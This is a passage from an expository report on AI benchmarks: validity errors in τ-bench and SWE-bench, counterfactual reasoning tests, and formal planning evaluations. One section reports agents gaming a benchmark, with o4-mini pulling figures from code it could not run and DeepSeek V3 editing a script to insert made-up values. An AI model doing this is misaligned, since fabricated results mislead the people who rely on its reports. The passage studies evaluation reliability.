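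Caban's paper combines three sources of error in one formula:

V<sub>total</sub> ≤ V<sub>1</sub> × V<sub>2</sub> × V<sub>3</sub>.

V<sub>1</sub> is the validity of the tasks, V<sub>2</sub> is how well simulated users match real ones, and V<sub>3</sub> is the reliability of the judging. With values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the total is at most 0.42. Caban calls the formula a heuristic, and it assumes that the three errors are independent. Caban gives the retail tasks of τ-bench a V<sub>1</sub> of 0.62, based on an idle agent's pass rate of 38%, but that rate is for the airline tasks. The retail rate is 6%, which would give a V<sub>1</sub> of 0.94. Caban found no usable V<sub>3</sub> for any of the benchmarks considered, so the formula can't yet give a total for any of them.

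Consistent verdicts aren't necessarily correct either. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 conversations on a later version of τ-bench and had a language model judge them. When the model judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of conversations, compared with the 50% expected from two coin flips.

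Human annotators found 11 conversations in which the agent had made a change that the policy forbade. The judge passed at least 10 of them, apparently because the conversations read smoothly. Im also tried a simple rule that compares whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one, and it caught all 11. But the rule needs the answer key to determine whether the task called for a change, which a real airline wouldn't have, and it would pass the idle agent on every task that calls for a refusal.

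### Whether experts accept work that passes

SWE-bench gives agents real issues from open-source software projects and runs tests on their fixes. Project maintainers consider more than test results when deciding whether to merge, or accept, a proposed code change, called a pull request (PR). *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluator METR, compares these two standards.

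Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 fixes by five models without knowing who had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to allow for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Averaged over the models, the acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7.

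The other 31 fixes, which covered 27 issues, had failed the tests. Among these, maintainers found a valid fix for only one issue. Failing SWE-bench is therefore good evidence that a fix is unacceptable, but passing is weak evidence that it is acceptable.

Maintainers rejected some fixes because they didn't solve the issue or broke other code, and these should have failed the tests. Other rejected fixes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. SWE-bench doesn't test for style, so rejections over style or conventions are a problem only if the score is read as the share of real issues an agent could handle alone.

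The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so the study doesn't show that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The benchmark score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the acceptance rate, but the evidence for this trend is weak. When the researchers include only models that were the best of their time, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

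OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that found similar problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark designed to be harder and more realistic than its predecessor. Software engineers judged 249 of its 731 public tasks to be broken, and a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they failed correct work. Others checked too little and passed incomplete work. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, yet the best models pass 80.3%. A model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most about 70%, so some of those passes must come from broken tasks.

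Automatic scoring can also undercount successes. Im describes an earlier project, AgentRewardBench, in which experts labelled 1,302 runs by web agents and found more successes than the benchmarks' fixed rules did.

### From a vague term to the wrong fix

Suppose a benchmark claims to measure whether agents "follow policy", but its developers never say whether an agent has to understand the policy or only avoid breaking it. This ambiguity can cause problems that build up in three steps.

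Some benchmark scores look comparable but aren't. One team may count an unchanged database as following policy, while another may also require the agent to explain its refusal. On τ-bench, for example, an airline score can come from the original 50 tasks, the 26 cleaner ones or the revised set, which kept the old task numbers even where the content changed. Ambiguous tasks also affect the measured gap between models. When Cao removed the seven ambiguous tasks, GPT-5's lead over Kimi K2 Thinking grew from 12.5 to 16.2 points. The evidence is less direct for broader terms such as "reasoning". Bean and colleagues show that definitions are often contested, but they don't measure how much scores change with the definition.

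The best-documented problem is that an agent can get credit for an ability it didn't use. This happens in real runs as well as in deliberate attacks on a benchmark. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports examples from CORE-Bench Hard, where agents have to reproduce results by running code. When o4-mini couldn't run a script, it searched the code for the figures instead. DeepSeek V3 edited the script to insert made-up values.

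*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case in ComtradeBench, where agents collect and clean trade records. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script that used no language model scored 96.8, because the harness carried out most of the task. The scoring program also gave invented records the same mark as correct ones, because it checked the records' format and the agent's report about them but never compared the records with the right answers.

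Finally, developers may fix the wrong thing. A team that wants a higher "policy" score could train its agent to refuse more requests, and the score would rise on every task where refusing is correct, even if the agent understood the rules no better. No study reviewed here shows a team doing this, but benchmark faults have looked like agent failures. A revision of Terminal-Bench (2026), a set of command-line tasks, changed 28 tasks that had problems such as outdated software or misleading instructions. Several tasks that no agent had solved then became solvable, and none remains unsolved. A developer who had studied those earlier failures to find an agent's weaknesses would have been studying faults in the tasks.

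After finding serious faults in SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of SWE-bench, OpenAI encouraged other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. It retracted that recommendation after the audit. We don't know how much work the recommendation misdirected. OpenAI warns that faulty benchmarks can distort safety decisions and research priorities, and Bean and colleagues warn that they can lead to poorly grounded policy. Both warnings are plausible, but neither source identifies a specific decision that went wrong because of a faulty benchmark.

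## Testing reasoning by changing the problem

Even a benchmark with sound tasks and a correct scoring program can mislead if the model has already seen the answers. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, which can include test questions and their solutions. Bean and colleagues suggested that repeating memorised answers doesn't count as reasoning. Researchers can test for memorisation by making a small change to the problem, which should make a model fail if it only repeats solutions it has seen.

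In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) call these failures robustness issues. The model seems to perform adequately, but minor changes to the task affect its performance.

### Arithmetic in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues describe a task as a function f<sub>w</sub> that turns an input x into an output y under a set of conditions w. Most tests vary only x. Wu and colleagues changed w to conditions that are less common in text but require the same general procedure, and called the results counterfactual tasks.

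In base 10, 35 + 27 is 62. In base 9, which has no digit above 8, 5 + 7 makes one nine with 3 left over, so the answer is 63. The method of adding columns and carrying is the same, but a model has probably seen far more sums in base 10.

They built 11 such tasks and gave them to four models. These are some of the results for GPT-4, the strongest of them, when the prompt asked it to think step by step:

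| Task | Usual conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 10: 98.2% | Base 9: 38.6% |
| Work out what a Python program returns | Lists count from 0: 73.5% | Lists count from 1: 24.8% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Normal setup: 87.8% | Knights and bishops swapped: 53.6% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises mostly fit common sense: 98.8% | Premises violate it: 82.7% |

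On the chess task, guessing would score 50%.

GPT-4 could have failed because it misunderstood the new conditions, so the researchers also asked much simpler questions about them. They asked for the number after a given one in base 9, and GPT-4 was right 90% of the time. It always gave the correct starting squares for the swapped chess pieces. Misunderstanding therefore explains little of the drop.

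The changed tasks might also be harder in themselves. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and that base 11 needs one more digit symbol than base 10. But GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16, which needs six more symbols than base 10, and only 56.5% in base 11. Base 16 is common in computing and base 11 is rare, so familiarity explains this difference better than difficulty does.

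When the prompt included 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. A model that had only memorised sums in base 10 couldn't have done this, so GPT-4 could evidently apply a more general procedure but often failed to do so without examples. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model, which fits these results better than the view that a model only reasons or only recites.

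### New numbers and irrelevant details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made smaller changes. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. They then generated 50 versions of each question to make 50 tests, each with 100 questions that needed the same steps as the originals.

"GSM-Symbolic" says that every model's performance dropped, but its own results are more mixed. Gemma2-9B, a small open model, fell from 87.0% on the original questions to an average of 79.1% on the new versions. GPT-4o hardly changed, going from 95.0% to 94.9%, and o1-mini rose from 93.0% to 94.5%.

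Gemma's scores on the 50 tests had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so its original score was about 2.6 standard deviations above their average. That is a large gap for one model, and 21 of the 25 models also did better on the originals than on a typical new version. However, all the models answered the same 100 originals, which may have had slightly easier numbers. Ivanova and colleagues also object to treating the original score as an exact value, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that the drops are not statistically significant under these critics' assumptions. The evidence that models had memorised GSM8K was therefore suggestive for some small models and weak for the best ones, even in 2024.

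Another version of the test adds steps. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 after that, which comes to $31. The hardest version adds a third rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, so the answer becomes $18. With two additions, Gemma2-9B's average fell to 41.8% and GPT-4o's to 88.0%. These drops are weak evidence of recall, because anyone makes more mistakes on longer problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to write a long chain of thought, scored 94.0%, slightly above its 92.7% without the additions.

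Adding an irrelevant detail lowered scores the most. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On such questions, GPT-4o scored 63.1% and o1-preview 77.4%. Most models improved little when shown eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant detail, whereas examples had helped GPT-4 a great deal in base 9.

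These models did the arithmetic correctly but misjudged which facts mattered. Some of the questions might also mislead people. One asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins if the buyer intends to give away three loaves and two muffins. The models left out the donated items, which is wrong according to the answer key. Pupils learn that details in a word problem usually matter, so some would probably make the same mistake.

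Newer models are much better at ignoring distractions, but they don't do better on every kind of trick question. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 93% on questions with many red herrings, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4o Mini. On questions that exploit a default assumption, Claude Opus with extended thinking scored 87% and GPT-4o Mini 7%. But on questions about negation and exceptions, GPT-5.4 with thinking scored 47%, below GPT-4o Mini's 73%. Developers have since released stronger models.

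### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) studied models that write long chains of thought. It came from a group at Apple that included several of the researchers behind *GSM-Symbolic*. They used puzzles because they could make a puzzle larger without changing its rules and check every move with a simulator. A model had to write out a complete list of moves, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

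The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of n disks. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To do this, the player moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. The minimum number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, which gives 2<sup>n</sup> − 1. Eight disks take at least 255 moves, and 15 take at least 32,767.

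Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles with few disks, but their accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks. Near that point the models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities", and some commentators took this as proof that the models could not reason at all.

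Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Claude Opus wrote. Lawsen first objected that a model could have the right method and still fail because the answer was too long to write out. A move takes about 10 tokens, so 15 disks need some 328,000 tokens, five times the 64,000 that the models could produce.

This objection is correct for the largest towers but doesn't explain the collapse. The move list for 12 disks fits within the token limit, at about 41,000 tokens, but the list for 13 takes 82,000 and doesn't fit. The list for 8 disks takes only about 2,550. An earlier draft of the reply put the maximum at 6 or 7 disks because it assumed that models wrote out the full list again after every move, but commenters pointed out that they don't.

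Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Early stopping may explain some failures, but it would leave a short list of correct moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the models typically made a wrong move around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for 8 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports no truncated answers when models had 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi, and likewise concludes that token limits were not the main constraint.

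Lawsen also points out that even a small chance of error on each move makes a long solution likely to fail. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all T moves right with probability p<sup>T</sup>. At 99% per move, it would solve the 5-disk puzzle 73% of the time and the 8-disk puzzle only 8% of the time. A steady error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. But a steady error rate can't fully explain these results, because the first mistake would then come at about the same point on average with 10 disks as with 12. Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, yet got past move 100 with 10.

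The objection to the river-crossing puzzle is correct. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the study included such cases. A model that correctly called them unsolvable would have scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from a revised version, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They maintain that their conclusion stands because the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves.

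In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On river crossing, they used only solvable cases. The model reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of moves was therefore a poor measure of difficulty. On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks.

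### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Lawsen also changed the required output to a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Several models succeeded in most of a small number of trials. Lawsen took this as evidence of intact reasoning, but the program is a standard textbook exercise that models are especially likely to have memorised. The models evidently knew a method, but they might not have been able to find one themselves.

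Shojaee and colleagues tried to separate finding a method from carrying it out by putting an algorithm in the prompt, but this didn't help. For the Tower of Hanoi, the result suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the method. Their other test was Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places. The result is less informative there because the prompt gave a trial-and-error search with many dead ends instead of a direct method.

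Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed how much depends on the harness in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their harness, MAKER, makes a separate model call for each move and provides only the information needed for that step. It samples answers until one leads by k votes, and it discards answers that show signs of error, such as a broken format. If the model is right with probability p and has only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

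p<sup>k</sup> / (p<sup>k</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>).

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote is wrong about once in 100 million moves. Using fairly small models that don't write a long chain of thought, the system made over a million moves without an error, enough to solve the puzzle with 20 disks.

Voting works only when the right answer is the most common one. If p is 0.4 and k is 3, the formula gives 23%, so voting makes the result worse. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports such cases in Checkers Jumping. The models received the best strategy and had to give one move at a time. In larger puzzles, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. Different models struggled with different positions, so these positions weren't simply harder than the rest. When o4-mini predicted eight moves ahead and the harness combined overlapping predictions,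 it could solve puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, which take 195 moves.

The largest tower that models can "solve" therefore has about 7 disks if they must write out the full list of moves, at least 15 if they write a program, and at least 20 if they make one move per call. Each is a reasonable operational definition, but they measure different abilities. Shojaee and colleagues measured whether a model could carry out a long procedure without an error or outside help. That is useful to know about an agent, but it is narrower than the claim about thinking in the study's title.

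### A control for each change

A drop after a change to the problem has several possible causes besides recall, and no single control rules them all out.

| Change | Another possible cause of the drop | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar rule | The model misunderstood it, or the task became harder | Ask simple questions about the rule, and compare rare rules with common ones |
| New numbers | Harder arithmetic | Test the arithmetic alone |
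| Extra steps | More chances for a mistake | Use familiar problems with as many steps |
| Irrelevant detail | The wording implies that it matters | Give people the same questions |
| Larger puzzle | A longer answer | Ask for single moves from positions throughout the puzzle |

Mirzadeh and colleagues used one of these controls when they checked that two of the models they tested could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. Harder arithmetic is therefore an unlikely cause of those models' drops. Tests that rename the symbols in a planning task, which the next section covers, also need a control for unfamiliar wording.

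A model may pass an altered test without reasoning. The questions in *GSM-Symbolic* are public, so later models may have trained on them. Højer, who proposed measuring how much a model's output changes when only the wording does, concedes that this would measure just the model's stability. A model's answers would be stable but wrong if it subtracted the small kiwis in every version of the question.

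### What a new proof shows

In autumn 2026, AI models proved theorems that nobody had proved before. The simplest form of the recall objection, that models repeat proofs from their training data, can't explain these results because there was no known proof to repeat. An overlooked proof in an obscure paper might explain one of them, but not the whole series.

A correct proof shows that the model, with its harness and any human help, produced a new and correct result. When the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the theorem, but they don't need to know how the model found the proof.

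Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as a process that uses logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. A new proof meets both conditions. A sceptic may well be right that the model recombined techniques from proofs in its training data, but human mathematicians also build on techniques they have learned, so that alone doesn't show that the model was recalling rather than reasoning.

The proof doesn't show how the model produced it. The model might have worked out the main idea first and then filled in the details, or it might have generated thousands of attempts and kept the one that passed a checker. The written chain of thought may not show which happened, since it doesn't necessarily reflect what the model did.

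Proving a new theorem also doesn't show how widely the ability carries over. Suppose a model tries 1,000 open problems and proves 50 of them. All 50 proofs may be correct, but the success rate is 5%, and one technique may solve all 50. Anyone who sees only the successes can't tell how general the ability is. Ability can be uneven even within puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed the 11-move river crossing. A model that proves a new theorem might still leave out a $40 change fee when it books a flight.

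Researchers could apply this section's method to the new theorems by removing an assumption that a theorem needs, so that the statement becomes false, and asking the model to prove the altered statement. If the model gave nearly the same proof without pointing out the gap, that would be evidence that it hadn't accounted for the assumption's role in the proof. A counterexample would be evidence that its ability extends beyond the original problem.

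## Testing plans against exact rules

The Tower of Hanoi has exact rules, so a short program can check every move a model makes. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI several decades older than language models, write equally exact rules for deliveries, lifts and hospital wards. A program can then check whether a plan works, so no person or language model has to judge it.

### A delivery in three actions

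A formal planning task has five parts, written Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s<sub>0</sub>, G⟩. S is the set of possible states, A is the set of actions, s<sub>0</sub> is the starting state and G is the set of goal states. The transition function γ gives the state γ(s, a) that results from taking action a in state s. If γ(s, a) is undefined, the action is impossible in that state.

A plan is a sequence of actions a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>T</sub>, and each action leads to a new state, s<sub>t</sub> = γ(s<sub>t−1</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>). *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) calls a plan executable if every action is possible in the state before it. The plan is valid if it also ends in a goal state.

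*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck that must deliver a package from Paris to London. The truck can be in either city, and the package can be in Paris, in London or on the truck, so there are six possible states. If the truck and the package both start in Paris, the plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it.

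Planners read such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard language of the field. A domain file describes the kinds of object and the possible actions, and a task file gives the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. Here is one way to write the drive action, the task and the plan:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (truck-at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
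  :effect (and (not (truck-at ?t ?from)) (truck-at ?t ?to)))

(:init (truck-at truck1 paris) (package-at box paris)
       (road paris london) (road london paris))
(:goal (package-at box london))

(load box truck1 paris)
(drive truck1 paris london)
(unload box truck1 london)
```

The words with question marks are placeholders for objects. The precondition lists the facts that must hold before the truck can drive, and the effect lists the facts that change when it does.

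A program called a validator starts from the initial facts and, for each action in the plan, checks the preconditions and applies the effects. It then checks whether the goal has been met. VAL, a widely used validator, also reports the first action that fails and which of its preconditions were not met.

Checking a plan takes one pass through it, but finding one can be much harder, because just 20 independent yes-or-no facts allow about a million states. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this kind of planning is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method solves all such planning problems quickly.

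### Five meanings of "can plan"

People who say that a model can plan may mean any of five things, and the delivery example shows how they come apart.

- **Every action is possible.** If the truck drives to London before loading, the next action fails because the package is still in Paris.
- **The plan reaches the goal.** Loading and driving are both possible, but without unloading, the package ends up on the truck.
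- **The plan is short.** An agent could load, unload, load again, drive and unload. This plan is valid but takes five actions when three would do.
- **The planner recognises impossible goals.** Without a road, the truck can't leave Paris. A program can prove that the goal is impossible by listing the two states that remain reachable, with the package in Paris or on the truck.
- **The agent checks the state before acting.** It might look up where the truck is before trying to load it. This applies only to agents that act as they go.

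Models with the same success rate can fail for different reasons. *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on ten tasks in which robots paint floor tiles without driving over wet paint. Every model failed all ten. GPT-4 broke a rule in nine of them. OpenAI's o1-preview broke a rule in three, and in the other seven it didn't produce a plan that would reach the goal.

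### PlanBench and "LLMs can't plan"

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues released PlanBench, a set of formal planning tasks for language models. Its best-known tasks come from Blocksworld, where an arm that holds one block at a time must rearrange stacks of blocks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues write that the models' plans often looked plausible but failed validation, especially when meaningless names replaced the names of actions and objects.

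Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues state their conclusion in the title of a 2024 paper, *LLMs can't plan, but can help planning in LLM-modulo frameworks*. In these frameworks, a model proposes plans and an exact verifier checks them, so correctness does not depend on the model.

This was a fair summary of the evidence at the time, but the tasks were small. Each Blocksworld task in PlanBench has at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 actions or fewer.

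Newer models have had mixed results on PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used four of the benchmark's problem sets. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the tasks on its own, but GPT-5.4 solved only 7% to 49%, depending on the set. A language model graded the plans by comparing them with reference plans, so it could have failed valid plans that took a different route. However, when GPT-5.4 translated the tasks into PDDL and a conventional planner solved them, the same judge passed 90% to 100%, so grading alone probably does not explain GPT-5.4's low scores. How much the model reasoned before answering may have mattered more.

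### Language models against planners

Corrêa and colleagues tested the newer models on much larger tasks, using a validator to check their plans. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that the models couldn't have seen the answers. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools.

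The study was first published in November 2025 and expanded with newer models in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and Scorpion Maidu, the best of three conventional planners, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, about as many as LAMA, a planner that researchers often use for comparison. The GPT models had improved rapidly. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, and GPT-4.1 solved 20.

Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu depends on the choice of domains:

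| Domain (45 tasks each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 45 | 30 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 44 | 23 |
| Miconic: carry passengers in a lift | 36 | 45 |
| Blocksworld: rearrange stacks of blocks | 34 | 29 |
| Transport: deliver packages by road | 30 | 33 |
| Floortile: paint a pattern on tiles | 25 | 21 |
| Rovers: collect samples and send data | 16 | 31 |
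| Sokoban: push boxes onto targets | 15 | 22 |

Spanner and Childsnack repeat the same pattern of actions many times, which suits language models. Without these two domains, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 181 to 156. The overall lead of 11 tasks is also small, given that each model has only one attempt. Still, the results show that the best language models now compete with specialised planners, which refutes the general claim that language models can't plan.

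Length alone no longer prevents models from writing valid plans. GPT-5 wrote a valid plan with 1,729 actions for the lift domain, whereas earlier models began to fail on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 255 moves. The lift problem is probably much more forgiving, though, because passengers can often travel in a different order without making the plan invalid.

The language models need far more hardware to run. A conventional planner uses one processor core and 8 GiB of memory, and it solves many tasks in seconds, although the planners were allowed up to 30 minutes per task. DeepSeek-R1, an open model that solved 157 tasks, needs over 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors. A language model also is not guaranteed to find a plan when one exists, and any plan it produces may be invalid, so its users still need the validator.

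### Scrambled names

A model might solve a delivery task by using what it knows about trucks rather than by following the stated rules. Corrêa and colleagues therefore replaced every name with a random string. This doesn't affect conventional planners, because they use names only as labels.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 of the scrambled tasks, 14 fewer than before scrambling. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1 from 20 to zero. The meaning of the words therefore helped all four models, though it helped Gemini 3.1 Pro only a little.

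Gemini's chain of thought shows that it consistently recognised four of the disguised domains, Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, from the structure of their rules, so it could have drawn on solutions from its training data. It never recognised the other four. With the domains disguised, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition had raised its score, we would expect a smaller drop in the recognised domains. The equal drops are good evidence against simple recall, though a model may recognise a domain without writing so in its chain of thought.

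In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed Blocksworld's predicates, the words for facts such as "on" and "clear", without changing the states, actions or shortest plans. The share of a language model's plans that were valid fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with every predicate renamed. The model attempted every task, and the additional failures came from badly formatted or impossible actions.

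Random strings remove familiar meanings, but they are also hard to read and copy. A better control would keep the words readable but make the problem look unfamiliar. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* by rewriting Blocksworld as a graph puzzle. Blocks became nodes, the table became a root, and the arm became a "transfer node" that holds one node at a time.

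Gemini 3 Pro could still solve large versions of the graph puzzle. In tasks that required collecting many blocks, it started to fail occasionally at about 90 goal blocks, earlier than in the ordinary Blocksworld version. In tasks that grew in every dimension at once, it solved some graph puzzles larger than any it solved as Blocksworld, but it was less reliable on the smaller ones. The familiar description seems to make the model more reliable, but the model can solve the puzzles without it.

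### How short the plans are

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, which always works but can waste moves.

Bohnet and colleagues measured the waste. In most of their tasks, the shortest plan moves every block that covers a goal block onto the table and then stacks the goal blocks. Moving a block takes two actions, so the shortest plan has length

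C<sub>opt</sub> = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(n − 1),

where depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b, and n is the number of goal blocks. One task asked for block b3 on top of b16. Seven blocks covered b3 and three covered b16, so the shortest plan has 2 × (7 + 3) + 2 = 22 actions.

Bohnet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro's valid plans track this optimum almost perfectly, even with over 100 goal blocks, until the model starts failing to find valid plans. But when they increased the number of goal blocks, Gemini found valid plans for about 58% of the tasks and optimal ones for only 21%, so most of its valid plans must have been longer than necessary, even if not by much.

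The next tasks had two goal blocks in each tower, so that clearing one affected the other. Gemini solved about as many tasks as before, but only 10% optimally, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% too long. Clearing everything first is the best strategy in the simpler tasks but not in these. This suggests Gemini used a reliable method and didn't search for the shortest plan.

The comparison with conventional planners is also less impressive than it sounds. The planners failed on many of these tasks, but Bohnet and colleagues gave them only 60 seconds, while Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes.

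### Planning before acting and while acting

A model that plans offline produces the whole plan before acting, while an agent that plans online acts, sees the result and then chooses its next action. *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning* (2023) compared the two, using a simulator that described the effects of each action to the model. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues later added impossible tasks and made agents choose between looking at the state and changing it.

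They wanted to test what other researchers had claimed for particular prompting methods and agent designs. For each ability, they chose a property that a program could check:

| Claimed ability | Methods credited with it | Property checked |
|---|---|---|
| Working towards a goal | Chain of thought, Plan-and-Solve, ReAct | The plan reaches the goal |
| Keeping track of the state and rules | Step-Back, ReAct | Every action is possible |
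| Searching and looking ahead | Tree of Thoughts | More successes and no wasted actions |
| Monitoring and repairing its own work | Self-Refine, Reflexion, Critic | Fewer failures than the same model without the method |
| Sensing before acting | ReAct, Critic | The agent looks at the state before each action |
| Recognising impossible tasks | All | It declares a task impossible if and only if no plan exists |
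| Reasoning efficiently | All | The gains justify the extra tokens and cost |

The study used 50 tasks, ten of them impossible, across five domains. Three domains were classics, including Blocksworld. The two new ones were balancing traffic between servers and assigning hospital beds. The models read the tasks in ordinary English, while a hidden PDDL version defined what was possible. Four models tried each task offline with six prompting methods and online with three agent designs, for a total of 1,800 runs.

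Online, an agent had seven tools for looking, one for acting and one for submitting its answer. In a server task, for example, it had to move all traffic to one server and switch off the other. Trying to switch off a server that still carried traffic ended the run immediately. A mistyped name only returned an error, so the flight agent's wrong booking code would have been harmless here.

The best offline combination was GPT-4o with chain of thought, which solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks, or 77.5%. GPT-4o solved 57.5% when asked directly for a plan. No prompting method produced a statistically significant gain after correction for the number of comparisons, but with only 40 tasks, a gain had to reach at least 25 percentage points to be significant, so chain of thought may still help. Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as asking directly and lowered the success rate of three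 of the four models.

Online, no combination solved more than 40% of the solvable tasks. Agents checked the current state right before only 7.3% of their actions, and in 58% of the runs where they acted at all, they never checked it. About two-thirds of the runs on solvable tasks ended because the agent tried an impossible action.

### Why acting need not be worse

Agents in this study did worse online than offline, even though Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that for every offline planner there is an online agent that does at least as well, given enough calls.

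The proof constructs an agent that starts with four calls, which return the task overview, the objects, the possible actions and the current state. Together these contain all the information in the offline description. The agent then runs the offline planner internally, carries out the resulting plan one action at a time, and submits. If the planner returns that the task is impossible, the agent submits that answer instead.

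The simulator and the offline validator are deterministic, start in the same state and follow the same rules. An agent can therefore carry out any valid offline plan online and reach the same goal state. A plan π with |π| actions requires 4 + |π| + 1 calls. A task whose shortest plan takes 10 actions allows 30 calls, enough for a plan of 25 actions. All the successful offline plans in the study fit within the limit.

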